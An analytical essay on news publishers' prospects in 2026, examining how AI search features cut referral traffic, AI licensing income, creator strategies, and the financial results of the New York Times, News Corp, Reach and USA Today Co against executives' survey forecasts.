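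Both estimates could be right. Suppose an overview cuts clicks by 40% on the searches where it appears, and that searches with and without an overview would otherwise lead to equally many clicks. If overviews appear on 10% of searches, total clicks fall by 4%. If they appear on half of searches, total clicks fall by 20%, which is half of the 40% decline that Chartbeat measured. How much of a publisher's decline overviews explain therefore depends heavily on how often Google shows them for the searches that used to lead to that publisher.

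*Habitual Publisher Traffic Is Collapsing* (Clarkson-Bennett, 2026) argued that AI is not the root cause of publishers' falling traffic, because direct visits and searches for publishers' own names had been falling for some time. If people are losing the habit of visiting news sites, better treatment by Google won't bring them back. But in the latest Chartbeat data, reported in *Google Search Decline Steepened To 40% YoY For Publishers* (Southern, 2026), direct traffic grew while Google traffic fell. Internal traffic (clicks from one page of a site to another) and "dark social" (mostly links shared in private messages) also grew.

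That growth helps explain how total traffic could hold up. It is not a full replacement, because internal clicks come from people already on the site, who can see more advertisements but aren't new readers.

### What the lost visits cost

A publisher can expect to lose nearly half its search traffic and still be confident if it doesn't rely heavily on search and advertising. Suppose publisher A gets 30% of its visits from search and 60% of its revenue from advertising. If its search traffic falls by 43%, it loses 12.9% of its visits (0.43 × 0.3) and 7.7% of its revenue (0.129 × 0.6). With the same fall, publisher B, which gets 10% of its visits from search and 20% of its revenue from advertising, loses less than 1% of its revenue.

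| Fall in search traffic | A: visits lost | A: revenue lost | B: visits lost | B: revenue lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17% (one year of the forecast) | 5.1% | 3.1% | 1.7% | 0.3% |
| 40% (Chartbeat, July 2025 to July 2026) | 12.0% | 7.2% | 4.0% | 0.8% |
| 43% (the three-year forecast) | 12.9% | 7.7% | 4.3% | 0.9% |
| 75% (the pessimistic fifth) | 22.5% | 13.5% | 7.5% | 1.5% |

The first row is the relevant one because the survey asked about the year ahead. An executive at publisher A who expected an even decline would have budgeted for a loss of about 3% in 2026, which a price rise or a few more events might cover. If A's traffic followed the Chartbeat average instead, the loss would be about 7%, which those measures would be less likely to cover.

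These calculations assume that advertising revenue is proportional to visits, that a visit from search earns as much as any other, that no other traffic changes, and that reader revenue stays the same. Some of these assumptions make the loss look too big. For example, a visitor from Google who reads one paragraph and leaves probably earns a publisher less than a regular reader who opens six articles.

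The last assumption understates the effect of losing search traffic, because search also brings in new subscribers. Suppose publisher B has 100,000 subscribers, loses 20% of them every year and recruits 20,000 replacements, a quarter of whom first arrived through search. If search traffic falls by 43% and the number of recruits from search falls by the same proportion, B recruits only 17,850 people a year. After three years it has about 94,800 subscribers, and the number eventually settles at 89,250, where the 20% who leave each year equal the new recruits.

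If subscriptions provide the other 80% of B's revenue, that is an eventual loss of 8.6%, more than A's loss from advertising. But the loss builds slowly. In the first year B has only 2% fewer subscribers than it would have had, which an executive asked about the next twelve months could reasonably ignore. Subscriptions therefore protect a publisher for a year, but it is much less certain that they will do so for ten.

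### Optimising for AI answers

Answer engine optimisation means shaping articles so that chatbots and AI search cite them. The Irish Times thought it "very unlikely to work", because chatbots summarise what they find and there is little reason for them to send people elsewhere. It also considered the effort futile because ChatGPT provided only 0.02% of news sites' referral traffic, while Google delivered 500 times as much.

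Newman called ChatGPT's contribution to traffic "little more than a rounding error". Yet on balance, publishers plan to put more effort into distribution through AI platforms (a net score of +61) and less into old-style search optimisation (−25).

On visits alone, the column is right. A publisher with 10 million referred visits a month would get about 2,000 of them from ChatGPT and a million from Google Search. Doubling the ChatGPT visits would add 2,000 a month, worth perhaps €20 if 1,000 visits bring in €10 of advertising. Raising visits from Google Search by 1% would add 10,000. Growth in ChatGPT visits won't change this soon. Chartbeat found that page views from ChatGPT had more than tripled in a year. Starting from 0.02%, they would have to triple every year for between five and six years to reach 9%, the share of page views that search lost in North America in a single year.

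But a net score measures how many people plan to do more, not how much more they plan to do. A publisher that had nobody working on AI visibility and assigns one person half-time counts the same as one that hires a department. The +61 covers Perplexity and Google's Gemini as well as ChatGPT.

Publishers' actions so far look modest. Digital Content Next, a trade body for online publishers, said Axios, Hearst Newspapers, Consumer Reports and Forbes were adding AI optimisation to their ordinary search work, and called their approach "measured rather than panicked". Experts interviewed for the Reuters Institute's *Life after SEO* in October thought building a brand's authority mattered more than chasing traffic. According to Abu-Fadel, Jessie Willms of the Guardian told the Institute that AI optimisation was not the first priority for anyone who hadn't done the basics.

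Nobody has a reliable method yet. Ezra Eeman, who directs AI work at WAN-IFRA, had seen many guides that contradicted one another. The sites that AI tools cite most also keep changing, from Wikipedia to Reddit to YouTube.

Axios tests likely questions and counts how often its journalism appears in the answers, but the same question can produce different citations each time. Suppose a publisher asks 50 questions and appears in 40% of the answers, then rewrites its articles and appears in 50%. The standard error of that difference is about ten percentage points, so chance alone could explain the improvement.

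Google's AI search is a better target for publishers than ChatGPT. In an Ipsos survey for the Association of Online Publishers, 37% of people shown Google's AI Mode said they would click on at least one news link, compared with 26% for ChatGPT and 41% for an ordinary Google search without an AI summary. In *Google may buy publishers time*, Buttle (2026), whose firm carried out the study with Ipsos, took this as a sign that Google gives publishers longer to adapt.

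But people are poor judges of how often they click. When the Pew Research Center tracked more than 68,000 real Google searches by 900 Americans, just 1% ended with a click on a source cited in an AI Overview. The two studies covered different Google products, and the Ipsos question focused on the kinds of search that matter most to publishers, but those differences seem unlikely to explain the whole gap between 37% and 1%.

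Eeman's best argument for the effort is that a publisher that appears in most answers on a subject can claim to be indispensable and ask an AI company for money. This argument has little to do with visits.

### Income from AI companies

Of the respondents, 20% expected a substantial amount of that licensing income, 49% a minor amount and 20% none. The Irish Times called the hope of licensing income "a minority view" and gave only the two 20% figures. With the 49% included, more than two-thirds of respondents expected some income. Even a small sum can matter, since licensing worth 2% of revenue would cover about a quarter of publisher A's 7.7% loss.

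By the time of the survey, OpenAI had signed deals with the Guardian, Schibsted and Axios, and Amazon had signed with The New York Times, Condé Nast and Hearst. Google followed in December 2025 but insisted that its payments were part of a partnership programme and not directly tied to AI licensing. Newman noted that the terms were opaque and that most of the big deals had gone to upmarket newspapers and news agencies.

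Abu-Fadel (2026) reports in *Publishers report traffic losses as Google expands AI search* that Google expanded its licensing pilots and payment tests in 2026, while publishers' court challenges to AI Overviews stalled. These developments have given most publishers little additional income to include in their budgets, partly because Google can end a pilot whenever it decides.

Publishers had also won little help from the American case over Google's search monopoly. In September 2025 Judge Amit Mehta declined to give them a way to keep their work out of Google's AI products, noting that no publisher had testified. Radsch argues that the Agarwal and Sen study supplies the missing evidence, too late for Mehta's ruling but in time for the competition authorities in the EU, UK, Brazil and India that are examining Google's AI search. DMG Media, which owns the Daily Mail, has told the UK authority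 that its click-through rates fell by as much as 89% in 2025, though that figure is a worst case rather than an average.

A right to opt out of AI search would help publishers with exclusive stories more than others. If ten newspapers report the same interest rate decision and one withdraws its article, the AI answer is just as good without it, and that newspaper loses its citation. If only one newspaper has the story, withdrawing it makes the AI answer worse, and an AI company might pay to include it. Eeman therefore suggests protecting premium journalism and leaving freely available material open to AI systems.

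So publishers with reporting that nobody else has stand to gain the most from licensing. That fits the upmarket publishers' optimism, but it also suggests that some of the local publishers who expected nothing from licensing may be too pessimistic. The only paper that covers a town council has such reporting, although it may lack the lawyers to sell it.

### Turning journalists into creators

In the survey, 76% of respondents said they would try to get staff to behave more like creators, and 39% worried about losing their best people to the creator economy. The Irish Times wrote that a company that builds up a journalist's personal brand may be training that person to leave, a tension it said the Institute's report "only partially acknowledges".

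The column attributed both views to "the same executives". If everybody answered both questions, between 15% (76 + 39 − 100) and 39% of respondents held both, and at least 37% wanted journalists to be more like creators without worrying about losing them.

Newman called journalists' departures a significant risk in a prediction headed "Journalists become more like creators but at what cost?", and gave Dave Jorgenson's exit from The Washington Post as an example. Publishers in the survey were more worried about creators taking their audience's attention (70%) than about creators taking their staff. A company that keeps its journalists anonymous also risks losing that attention to creators.

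Publishers can reasonably promote their journalists while fearing that some will leave, if the gains exceed the losses. If a publisher promotes ten journalists, each brings in an extra €30,000 a year, and every departure costs €100,000 in lost audience and recruitment, the plan makes money as long as fewer than three leave each year. But departures won't be random, because the most popular journalist has the best reasons to go. If one person instead brings in €200,000 of the €300,000 total, losing that person removes most of the extra revenue.

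Half of respondents planned to work with outside creators and 31% planned to hire some. Publishers can reduce the risk that a creator leaves and takes the audience along. The Daily Mail's DMG New Media unit has around 60 young creators, designers and video editors who build audiences for the group's own accounts, and Mediahuis's SPIL service in the Netherlands has several presenters in their twenties. An audience that follows a group is less likely to leave with one of its members. The Independent went further by putting its name on a football channel that the YouTuber Adam Clery already ran, so it did not depend on making an employee famous.

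Some creator deals reportedly give most of the income to the talent, and such deals don't protect the rest of a company. Vox Media shares revenue with the presenters of the podcast *Pivot*, but it began selling parts of its business in May 2026 because of the "decimation of search traffic", according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks*.

On credibility, Ivaylo Stanchev, editor-in-chief of Capital in Bulgaria, told the survey that his newspaper was writing rules for journalists who also want to work as individual creators. Such rules can forbid a reporter to advertise a bank while covering banks, but they are less useful against the subtler pressure of a video format that rewards strong opinions and so tends to pull reporters towards them. The Institute's own research found that much creator content is opinion.

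### Whether every publisher can be distinctive

Executives gave original investigations and on-the-ground reporting a net score of +91, analysis and explanation +82, and human stories +72. General news scored −38, and service journalism, such as consumer guides and how-to advice, scored −42.

Newman's *Publishers focus on distinctiveness and trust* gives the survey question, which was what would be more or less important "for newsrooms to focus on", thinking about how journalism could compete in the era of AI. That is broader than a question about publishers' own plans, though news coverage has generally treated the scores as plans. An executive could agree that newsrooms should do more investigations without having the budget for one, so the score of +91 may partly reflect how easy it is to approve of investigative reporting in a survey.

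The executives who do follow the plan can all be distinctive at once, at least in what they report. If five newspapers each send a reporter to the same ministry press conference, an AI answer needs only one of their accounts. If four of those reporters investigate hospitals, schools, housing and the police instead, readers get four stories that would not otherwise exist and still learn what the minister said.

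Publishers compete for limited reader revenue, so they could all become more distinctive and still, on average, sell no more than before. They may also need the investigations just to keep the subscribers they have. In that case, the plan protects a company from decline but gives no reason to expect growth.

Originality also protects a story less than it seems to. If a newspaper spends six months establishing that a hospital hid its death rates, rivals can report the finding within minutes of publication and a chatbot can summarise it in one sentence. Martin Schori, head of AI at the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet, concluded that publishers should concentrate on journalism that can't easily be summarised in three bullet points. That favours narrative, analysis and a recognisable voice over plain factual scoops, which are among the easiest things to summarise, however valuable they are to the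 public.

Cutting back on service journalism will also reduce publishers' search traffic, even if Google changes nothing, because travel guides, product reviews and television listings bring in many readers from search. Some of the 43% fall that executives forecast may therefore result from their own plans. That makes the forecast less alarming, because a company that chooses to give up those visits also saves the cost of attracting them. But a publisher that depends on advertising may have used the revenue from those pages to pay its reporters.

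Automation is supposed to fill that gap. At Newsquest, a regional UK publisher, more than 30 "AI-assisted reporters" use an AI tool to draft up to 30 stories a day, which staff check. The company says this frees their colleagues for original work. Using AI for press releases is consistent with sending reporters to court, despite the column's complaint that publishers want human journalism while automating everything else.

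Almost all respondents (97%) called back-end automation important, but 67% said AI had saved no jobs so far, 16% had reduced staff slightly and 9% had added roles or costs. The survey didn't measure whether time saved on routine work had gone into better reporting without changing the number of staff. But a publisher counting on automation to pay for new investigative reporters in 2026 was relying on savings that most of the industry had not yet made.

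## How news companies fared in 2026

The executives answered the survey in November and December 2025, and several large publishers have since reported results up to September 2026. These results can show whether the kinds of publisher Newman expected to do well did better than those he expected to struggle, but not which respondents were right, because the survey doesn't name any companies.

### What counts as a good year

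The survey asked executives about "your company's business prospects" and let them decide what good prospects were. Revenue is the simplest measure, because it shows whether readers and advertisers are paying more or less than before. Subscriber numbers show whether a publisher is replacing the readers it loses.

Profit is harder to interpret because it can rise while revenue falls. A publisher that loses £10 million of revenue and cuts £12 million of costs makes £2 million more than the year before, and its finance director may call that a good year. An executive may also judge the year against the budget. If the budget assumed a 10% fall in revenue and the actual fall was 7%, the company did well by that standard, even though it is smaller.

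Job cuts and closures are better evidence about the state of journalism than about a company's prospects. They often mean that a company is in trouble, but a company can also make them to stay profitable.

The table shows the latest results of four large publishers, compared with the same period a year earlier.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Revenue | Profit | Compared with forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
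| The New York Times Company | July–September | +9.7% | Adjusted operating profit up 13.9% | Revenue slightly above |
| News Corp | July–September | +6% | Net income up 42% | Revenue above |
| USA Today Co | July–September | −7.4% | Net loss of $4.6m, after a loss of $39.2m | Revenue below, loss per share smaller |
| Reach | January–June | −9.0% | Adjusted operating profit of £43.0m, slightly lower | "On track" for the full year |

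### The New York Times and News Corp

The New York Times had a good year by all these measures except print. *New York Times Faces AI Questions as Digital Subscriber Growth Shines* (Katz, 2026) reported third-quarter revenue of $768.5 million, just above the $766.9 million analysts expected. Revenue from digital-only subscriptions rose 14.6% to $421.3 million.

Sources disagree about how much the New York Times's net profit rose. Katz put it at $97.4 million, up 19.2%, while the Polish trade site Press.pl, in *"The New York Times" w III kwartale zyskał ok. 420 tys. subskrybentów*, gave $110.5 million, up 35.3%. Both growth rates imply a profit of about $81.7 million a year earlier, so the sources differ only on the 2026 figure.

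The company gained 420,000 digital subscribers in the third quarter. PPC Land reported gains of 310,000 in the first quarter and 280,000 in the second. The company's gains for the second and third quarters totaled 700,000, close to the 690,000 it added in the same months of 2025.

The New York Times aims to have 15 million subscribers by the end of 2027. To get there from 13.76 million, it needs to add about 250,000 in each of the next five quarters. It added more digital subscribers than that in five of the last six quarters. Its print subscribers fell from 570,000 to 540,000 in a year, as Owen reported, but that loss is small compared with the digital gains.

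The number of digital subscribers rose by about 12% in a year while the revenue from them rose by 14.6%, so part of the growth came from the average subscriber paying roughly 2% more. Digital advertising revenue also rose, by 20.7% to $114 million in the second quarter, PPC Land reported, at a time when many publishers were blaming lost traffic for falling advertising income.

AI did cause the company some trouble. Owen noted that Wirecutter, its product recommendation site, was looking for other sources of income as AI reduced its search traffic. The company also spent $3.8 million on its lawsuit against OpenAI in the quarter, bringing its spending on generative AI lawsuits since 2024 to $36.7 million. The quarterly amount was about 2.5% of its adjusted operating profit, but a small newspaper could not afford it.

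News Corp, which publishes The Wall Street Journal, The Times of London and many Australian newspapers, also had a strong year, but much of its growth came from outside news. It reported that revenue rose by 7% to $9.03 billion in the year to June 2026, or by 4% excluding currency movements, acquisitions and disposals. It said its main sources of growth were digital property listings, book publishing and Dow Jones, the division that includes The Wall Street Journal. In the quarter to June, revenue rose by 21% at REA Group, its Australian property business, and by 15% in book publishing.

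Dow Jones grew by 7% in that quarter, but part of that growth came from selling risk and compliance data to companies, a business that grew by 11%. Digital-only subscriptions to The Wall Street Journal, a more useful measure for journalism, averaged 4.66 million between July and September, up from 4.46 million in the previous quarter, according to Editor and Publisher's *News Corp revenue rises, with growth across most segments*.

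Most of News Corp's other newspapers belong to a separate division, News Media. Its revenue for April to June rose 5% to $574 million, AdNews reported in *News Corp posts record results as its pursues 'pilferers'* (2026). That was about a quarter of the company's total. Extra licensing income and the football World Cup, which won't return until 2030, helped the division. Currency movements may also have helped, since they added $71 million to the whole company's revenue over the same three months.

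These results show that executives' confidence was justified at two of the best-known subscription publishers. But anyone who had read the previous year's accounts also had good reason to be confident in December 2025, so the results provide little evidence about whether executives can see a change coming.

### Reach and USA Today Co

Reach, the largest commercial news publisher in the UK and Ireland, owns the Mirror, the Express and many local titles. It reported that its revenue fell by 9.0% to £232.9 million in the first half of 2026. Digital revenue, which was supposed to replace print revenue, fell by 11.4% because other services sent fewer readers to its sites.

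Yet Reach made an adjusted operating profit of £43.0 million, 18.5% of its revenue. The New York Times's adjusted margin in the third quarter was 19.5%. The companies define the measure differently and the periods differ, but Reach's margin was almost as high as the Times's even though Reach's revenue was falling by 9% while the Times's was growing by nearly 10%.

Reach did this by cutting costs by 10.3%. That implies savings of about £22 million, nearly as much as the £23 million it lost in revenue. Its chief executive, Piers North, said the company was on track to meet market expectations for the year and would "remain confident in our ability to navigate uncertainty".

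If North had answered the Institute's question in those terms, his answer would have counted towards the 53%, and it would have had some basis. Reach has low debt, at 0.4 times its annual earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation, and expects to finish paying off its pension deficit in 2028, which will free cash for other uses.

Investors were less impressed. Tobitt (2026), in *Reach moves away from 'volume' as traffic, revenue and share price plunge*, called the half-year results disappointing and reported that North was changing the company's approach. Reach had relied on publishing heavily and attracting as many page views as possible, but by September its main measure of success was "active engaged time" (Tobitt, *Reach to cut editorial team by further 160 jobs*, 2026). Reach may have met its profit target, but not in the way it planned, since it had to replace its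 strategy halfway through the year.

The new approach includes subscriptions. Tobitt's *Reach hits 50,000 paid subscribers in under nine months* (2026) reported that the company reached that number just under nine months after it began to introduce them. The subscribers are spread over 19 brands, an average of about 2,600 each. At £4 a month each, they would bring in £1.2 million in half a year, roughly a twentieth of the revenue that Reach lost in the first half of 2026.

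Cost cuts can protect profit for a while, but the business still gets smaller. If Reach's revenue and costs both fell by 9% a year, its margin would stay the same, but its revenue and profit would both be 38% lower after five years. Answers to a question about the next twelve months would reflect almost none of this long-term decline.

USA Today Co had similar trouble and made no profit. Its third-quarter revenue fell by 7.4% to $519.2 million, according to Editor and Publisher's *USA TODAY announces $100 million cost-cutting program as quarterly revenue falls 7.4%*. The chief executive, Michael Reed, blamed inflation and changes in how people search. Digital revenue fell by 5.1%, and other revenue, mostly from print and commercial work, fell by about 9%.

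USA TODAY's net loss shrank from $39.2 million to $4.6 million. 24/7 Wall St.'s *USA TODAY (TDAY) Q3 2026* (2026) attributed part of the improvement to gains on asset sales, a tax benefit, money recovered for its legal costs against Google, and an accounting gain on a stake it already held. Reorganisation costs added to the loss. None of these items is evidence that readers or advertisers were spending more.

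Revenue from digital-only subscriptions grew for the third quarter in a row, and the average subscriber paid a record $10.82 a month. The company expects digital revenue to exceed half of its total during 2027. That target is weaker than it seems, because the digital share can rise even when digital revenue falls, as long as print revenue falls faster. This happened in the past year, when the digital share rose from about 47% to 48%.

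USA Today Co is also cutting $100 million a year from its costs. Its quarterly revenue fell $41.5 million from a year earlier. If revenue fell by that much every quarter, the decline would total $166 million over a full year, and the cuts would cover about 60% of it. The company owes $952.9 million.

USA Today Co's longer-term prospects may depend more on its lawsuit against Google over online advertising than on its newspapers. The company calculates its damages at $901 million up to 2024, slightly more than its entire stock market value, and the court could triple any award. But the trial doesn't start until April 2027, so it had little bearing on an executive's answer about 2026.

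### An advertising business that grew

Reach and USA Today Co fit the idea that publishers dependent on advertising and print are in decline, but People Inc., the American publisher of People magazine and many lifestyle titles, fits it less well. Programmatic Spain's *Los grandes publishers crecen en ingresos, pero afrontan nuevos retos* listed it with The New York Times, Reuters and News Corp among large publishers whose revenue was still growing, although all four expected growth to slow because of falling traffic and more demanding advertisers.

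People Inc. had a year of growth even though lifestyle publishers are among those most exposed to AI-written search answers. That growth and the rise in advertising at The New York Times suggest that advertising income isn't necessarily a weakness, though it probably is when it depends on anonymous visitors sent by Google. A publisher that can sell advertisers a known audience or a well-known brand may do much better with the same number of page views.

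This matters for any test of Newman's explanation that sorts the survey's respondents into subscription and advertising companies. People Inc. would fall in the advertising group, which would be expected to be weak, so a confident answer from the company would look like evidence against Newman. It might only show that the groups were badly chosen.

### Local papers, broadcasters and digital-born outlets

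Newsquest did better than its parent, USA Today Co, in one respect. Brooker (2026) reports in *Newsquest grows profit as online subscribers rise to 159,000* that Newsquest's profit grew in 2025 although its revenue fell, and that it reached 159,000 online subscribers. That is three times as many as Reach has. Results varied within the group, and profit fell at Newsquest Community Media, the former Archant newspapers.

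These accounts came out in September 2026 but cover the year before the one the executives were asked about. The same is true of the accounts of London's Standard, whose revenue fell by 40% in 2025 after it closed its daily print newspaper. Its loss nevertheless shrank to £8.3 million, Tobitt (2026) reported in *Print closure helps Standard reduce losses to £8.3m*. A manager at the Standard could see the smaller loss as progress, even though Londoners had lost their daily paper.

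Political advertising before the November midterm elections gave broadcasters an advantage in 2026 that had nothing to do with their strategy. Scripps, which owns local television stations across the US, took in $82.6 million from these ads in the third quarter and made a profit. Keys (2026), in *Scripps sees profitable Q3 following political ad surge*, reported that the company also laid off 20% of its workforce.

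American television executives knew in December 2025 that there would be elections in 2026, so an executive at a company like Scripps could feel confident about the year ahead without believing that local television news had much of a future. The next year without national elections will be a harder test of that confidence. Part of the US contribution to company confidence may rise and fall with the election calendar, though broadcasters in all countries made up only 19% of the sample. The survey for 2024, a presidential election year, found low company confidence, so the effect can't be very large.

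Digital-born outlets were 22% of the sample, but many are private or belong to larger groups, so their results are harder to follow. Vox Media's decision to sell parts of its business is a bad sign for outlets that relied on search. It isn't evidence of how the small membership sites and newsletters in the same category fared, since the loss of Google traffic may have barely affected them.

### Job cuts and closures

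Some of the deepest cuts announced during the year were at privately owned companies, which, unlike listed ones, mostly do not have to publish their results. In January, a few weeks after the survey ended, the owner of the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette said it would close the paper in May. In February, The Washington Post, which Jeff Bezos owns, laid off about a third of its staff.

The Washington Post doesn't fit a simple division between strong subscription publishers and weak advertising ones. It sells subscriptions to an educated national audience, much as The New York Times does, yet it had a terrible year. It had never had as many subscribers as the Times, and it lost many of those it had in 2024.

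In September, Reach proposed cutting 160 editorial jobs and closing three websites, Kent Live, Aberdeen Live and Galway Beo. Tobitt called these "further" cuts, so they came on top of earlier ones. Closing Aberdeen Live would probably do little harm to Reach's profit and may even help it, but readers in Aberdeen would lose a source of local news.

Reach kept its profit almost steady by cutting its spending, including some of its spending on journalism. This supports the explanation that journalism and news businesses have different prospects.

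These announcements can't be combined into a 2026 total comparable to Press Gazette's count of more than 3,000 journalism jobs cut in the UK and US in 2025. Reach gave a number of editorial posts. Scripps's 20% covers its whole workforce, including people who sell advertising or maintain transmitters. USA Today Co announced a saving in dollars and didn't say how many jobs would go. A total would require guessing how many of those affected were journalists, and the error in those guesses would be larger than the year-to-year differences we want to measure.

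Even a proper count of job cuts would miss new hires and posts left empty when people retire. A newspaper that cut 50 reporters and hired 30 video producers would add 50 to the count, while one that left 50 retirees' posts empty would add none, despite a larger net loss of journalists.

### Another survey of publishers' expectations

About half of the period covered by WAN-IFRA's summer 2025 survey fell in 2026. The 62.9% of respondents who were optimistic can't be compared directly with the Institute's 53%, because WAN-IFRA's survey had no neutral group.

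If the Institute had asked a two-way question, the 53% of respondents who were confident would presumably have chosen "optimistic". To reach the same 62.9%, another 9.9% of the sample would have had to join them, which is only about 21% of those who had not said they were confident. In the Institute's survey for 2025, almost three-quarters of the people who weren't confident about their companies were neutral, and some neutral people would surely lean towards optimism if they had to choose.

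If half of the neutral respondents in the Reuters Institute's survey had chosen optimism instead, 72% would have been optimistic, well above WAN-IFRA's result. Most publishers in both surveys therefore expected a decent year. The Institute's respondents may have been more hopeful, but the samples are too different to say so firmly.

Agreement between the surveys doesn't make the forecasts accurate, and neither survey published company results to check them against.

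### How well the results fit the division

Newman's distinction between strong and weak publishers describes these companies fairly well. The New York Times and The Wall Street Journal added subscribers, while Reach and USA Today Co lost revenue and blamed search or referrals. In the same country and the same quarter, one company's revenue grew by 9.7% while another's fell by 7.4%, a gap we would not expect if the two groups had similar prospects.

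An industry total would hide the differences between companies. The New York Times and USA Today Co together took in $1,288 million in the third quarter, about 2% more than a year earlier, but one was expanding quickly while the other was starting a large round of cuts.

Revenue grew at The New York Times, News Corp, People Inc. and Reuters and shrank at Reach and USA Today Co. These results can't show whether the confidence of 53% of executives was justified, because all six companies are large and publish mainly in English, and several were already well known as successes or struggling companies before 2026 began. A different choice of six could have included any number of growing companies, from none to six.

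This comparison leaves out the Northern European publishers that Newman singled out and the smaller publishers in Africa, Asia and Latin America that took part in the survey. Strong results in 2026 at companies such as Norway's Schibsted would support his account more directly than another good year at The New York Times, which has a worldwide English-language market and very few true competitors.

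The results also make it harder to apply the proposed test of whether executives at weaker publishers were less confident. Reach would be in the weak group by revenue but close to the strong group by profit margin. Its executives could have been confident because they expected to cut costs as fast as revenue fell, and they would have been broadly right about the first half of the year. Confidence at a declining publisher is therefore not good evidence of comparative optimism unless we know which measure the executive had in mind.

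Several of the good results may not last. The World Cup and the midterm elections brought in money that companies won't get in 2027, and they can sell an asset only once. Some of the bad results may improve if Reach's subscriptions keep growing or USA Today Co wins its case. When a newspaper cuts its court reporter, the savings appear in its accounts within months, but subscribers may not leave until they have gone a year or two without finding anything they want to read.

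A single year can't settle whether the executives were too hopeful, even with every company's accounts. If each confident executive had put the chance of a good year at 70%, about three in ten should have been disappointed, and a shock like the one in 2022 would disappoint far more at once. In the year to September 2026, search traffic fell steeply, but there was no industry-wide collapse in advertising, at least at the largest companies. Publishers with other ways to reach readers could withstand that, which is roughly what their executives had expected.
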